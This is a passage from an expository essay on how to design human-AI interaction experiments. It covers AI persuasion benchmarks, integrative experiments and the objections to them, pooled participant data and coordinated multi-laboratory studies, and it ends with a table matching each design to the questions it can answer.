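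A large experiment can still include a poor comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four chatbots and one of two prompts, which makes the chatbots easy to compare with each other. But the human alternative was a 30-to-60-second video, while a chatbot conversation could last more than eight minutes. A difference between the video and the chatbots could come from the length or format as much as from the AI.

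*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has a fairer human baseline, with laypeople, competitive debaters and professional canvassers all persuading by text. The AI changed attitudes by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). The study had only 19 canvassers, all from one British firm, so they may not represent the profession.

None of these experiments measures human-AI synergy. Berger and colleagues call for researchers to explore the design space for AI-assisted decisions systematically, varying feedback experimentally.

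### Objections and replies

*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* was published with commentaries and a reply. Many of the commentaries concern who chooses the features. Olsson and Galesic worry that a list drawn from past studies will miss whatever those studies overlooked, and Clark and colleagues worry that researchers will omit features that threaten their own theories. Musslick and colleagues warn that settling on a design space too early could hinder the search for better kinds of experiment. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that the list can change as results come in, and they welcome proposals that rival researchers draw it up together.

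Vaynberg and colleagues raise the harder problem that two teams can use the same word for different things. Research on AI advice has many examples, such as "overreliance" and "explanation". The reply that ordinary experiments have the same problem is true, but in an integrative experiment a single poor definition affects every condition.

Cost is the most practical objection. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that a typical paper costs about $100,000 in labour and $1,000 in data collection, so a hundred papers would cost about $10 million. They estimate $2 million for an integrative experiment that collects ten times as much data as all those papers combined and takes ten times the labour of a single paper. The calculation is rough and assumes that one project could replace decades of separate thinking about a problem.

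The cost also depends on who the participants are. At $5 each, the 4,160 people in the worked example would cost about $21,000. The same number of radiologists at $200 each would cost $832,000, and the researchers might not be able to recruit that many. Shea and Woolley fear that large projects will concentrate power in rich institutions. Almaatouq and colleagues answer that small laboratories could share the software and data once they exist. That would help small laboratories with analysis, but whoever funds the project would still choose the features.

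Other critics fear a loss of theory. Baron argues that experiments can establish that a cause exists but not how general it is, and that controlled experiments on one cause at a time explain more than a "blindly empirical" search. Almaatouq and colleagues respond that nearly every plausible effect on human behaviour exists somewhere, so showing that one exists adds little. They would judge a theory first by how well it predicts new experiments, and they accept that an accurate theory may be too complicated to feel like an explanation. Accurate predictions are enough for a hospital choosing among known interfaces, but someone designing a new kind of interface needs to know why the old ones worked, because a predictive model covers only the features it was built on.

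A model built on one population may also fail in another. Alsobay and colleagues recruited from two online platforms and did not vary the population, so they describe their predictive accuracy as probably optimistic. Comparing populations takes many more participants. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with 400 people in each of six countries. The full sample of 2,400 was large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two designs, but within one country the difference had to be at least 0.40 to be reliably detected.

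### Pooling participant-level data

Researchers who can't afford a new experiment of this size can collect the raw data from existing ones, as in the reanalysis of ten datasets on how people use AI advice. They can apply one rule for excluding participants, calculate every outcome in the same way and see how people change from one case to the next.

Raw data also let analysts compare people within the same experiment. Suppose that in each of two experiments, people who scored 10 points higher on a separate pre-test gained 2 points less from AI. If one experiment tested novices with a weak AI and the other tested experts with a strong one, the novices might average 60% alone and gain 4 points, while the experts average 80% and gain 8. The published averages would then suggest that AI helps skilled people more. Analysts can find the pattern within experiments by giving each experiment its own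 average in the model, so that the model compares people only with others in the same experiment.

This requires little beyond the analysts' time, but it can't provide results for combinations that nobody tested. It also depends on researchers sharing their data, and Berger and colleagues note that there are few public datasets on how people learn to use AI. Researchers who share their data may have run more careful studies than those who don't.

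### Coordinated studies by several laboratories

Laboratories can also agree on a task, a set of cases, the AI's answers and the outcome measure, and then each recruit their own participants. The Many Labs projects repeated well-known psychology experiments in this way. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories, tests findings in a wider range of populations. If every laboratory runs the same experiment, the results show how much an effect varies between groups of people, but only for that task.

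Almaatouq and colleagues suggest giving each laboratory different combinations from a design space. In the worked example, eight laboratories could each test eight of the 64 combinations on 40 people. A laboratory with unusually skilled participants could make its combinations look good, so each laboratory should also run one shared condition. This raises the total from 2,560 people to 2,880, or 360 per laboratory.

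This seems the most realistic way to include professionals in human-AI research, since few hospitals could supply thousands of doctors but many could supply 20 or 30. The laboratories would have to use saved AI answers or a fixed version of the model, because an update halfway through would change the experiment for some of them.

### Which design suits which question

| Design | Question it can answer | What remains unknown |
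|---|---|---|
| Single experiment | Does this change help these people with this task? | Whether it helps elsewhere |
| Meta-analysis of published results | How large have the effects been, and how much do they vary? | Which differences between studies caused the variation |
| Pooled participant-level data | Who gained most within the existing experiments, and did people improve with practice? | The effect of combinations that nobody tested |
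| Same experiment in several laboratories | Does the effect hold for different groups of people? | Whether it holds for other tasks and systems |
| Megastudy | Which of these treatments works best for this population and outcome? | Why the best one works |
| Integrative experiment | How do features combine, and what result should we expect from an untested combination? | The effect of features, tasks and people outside the design space |
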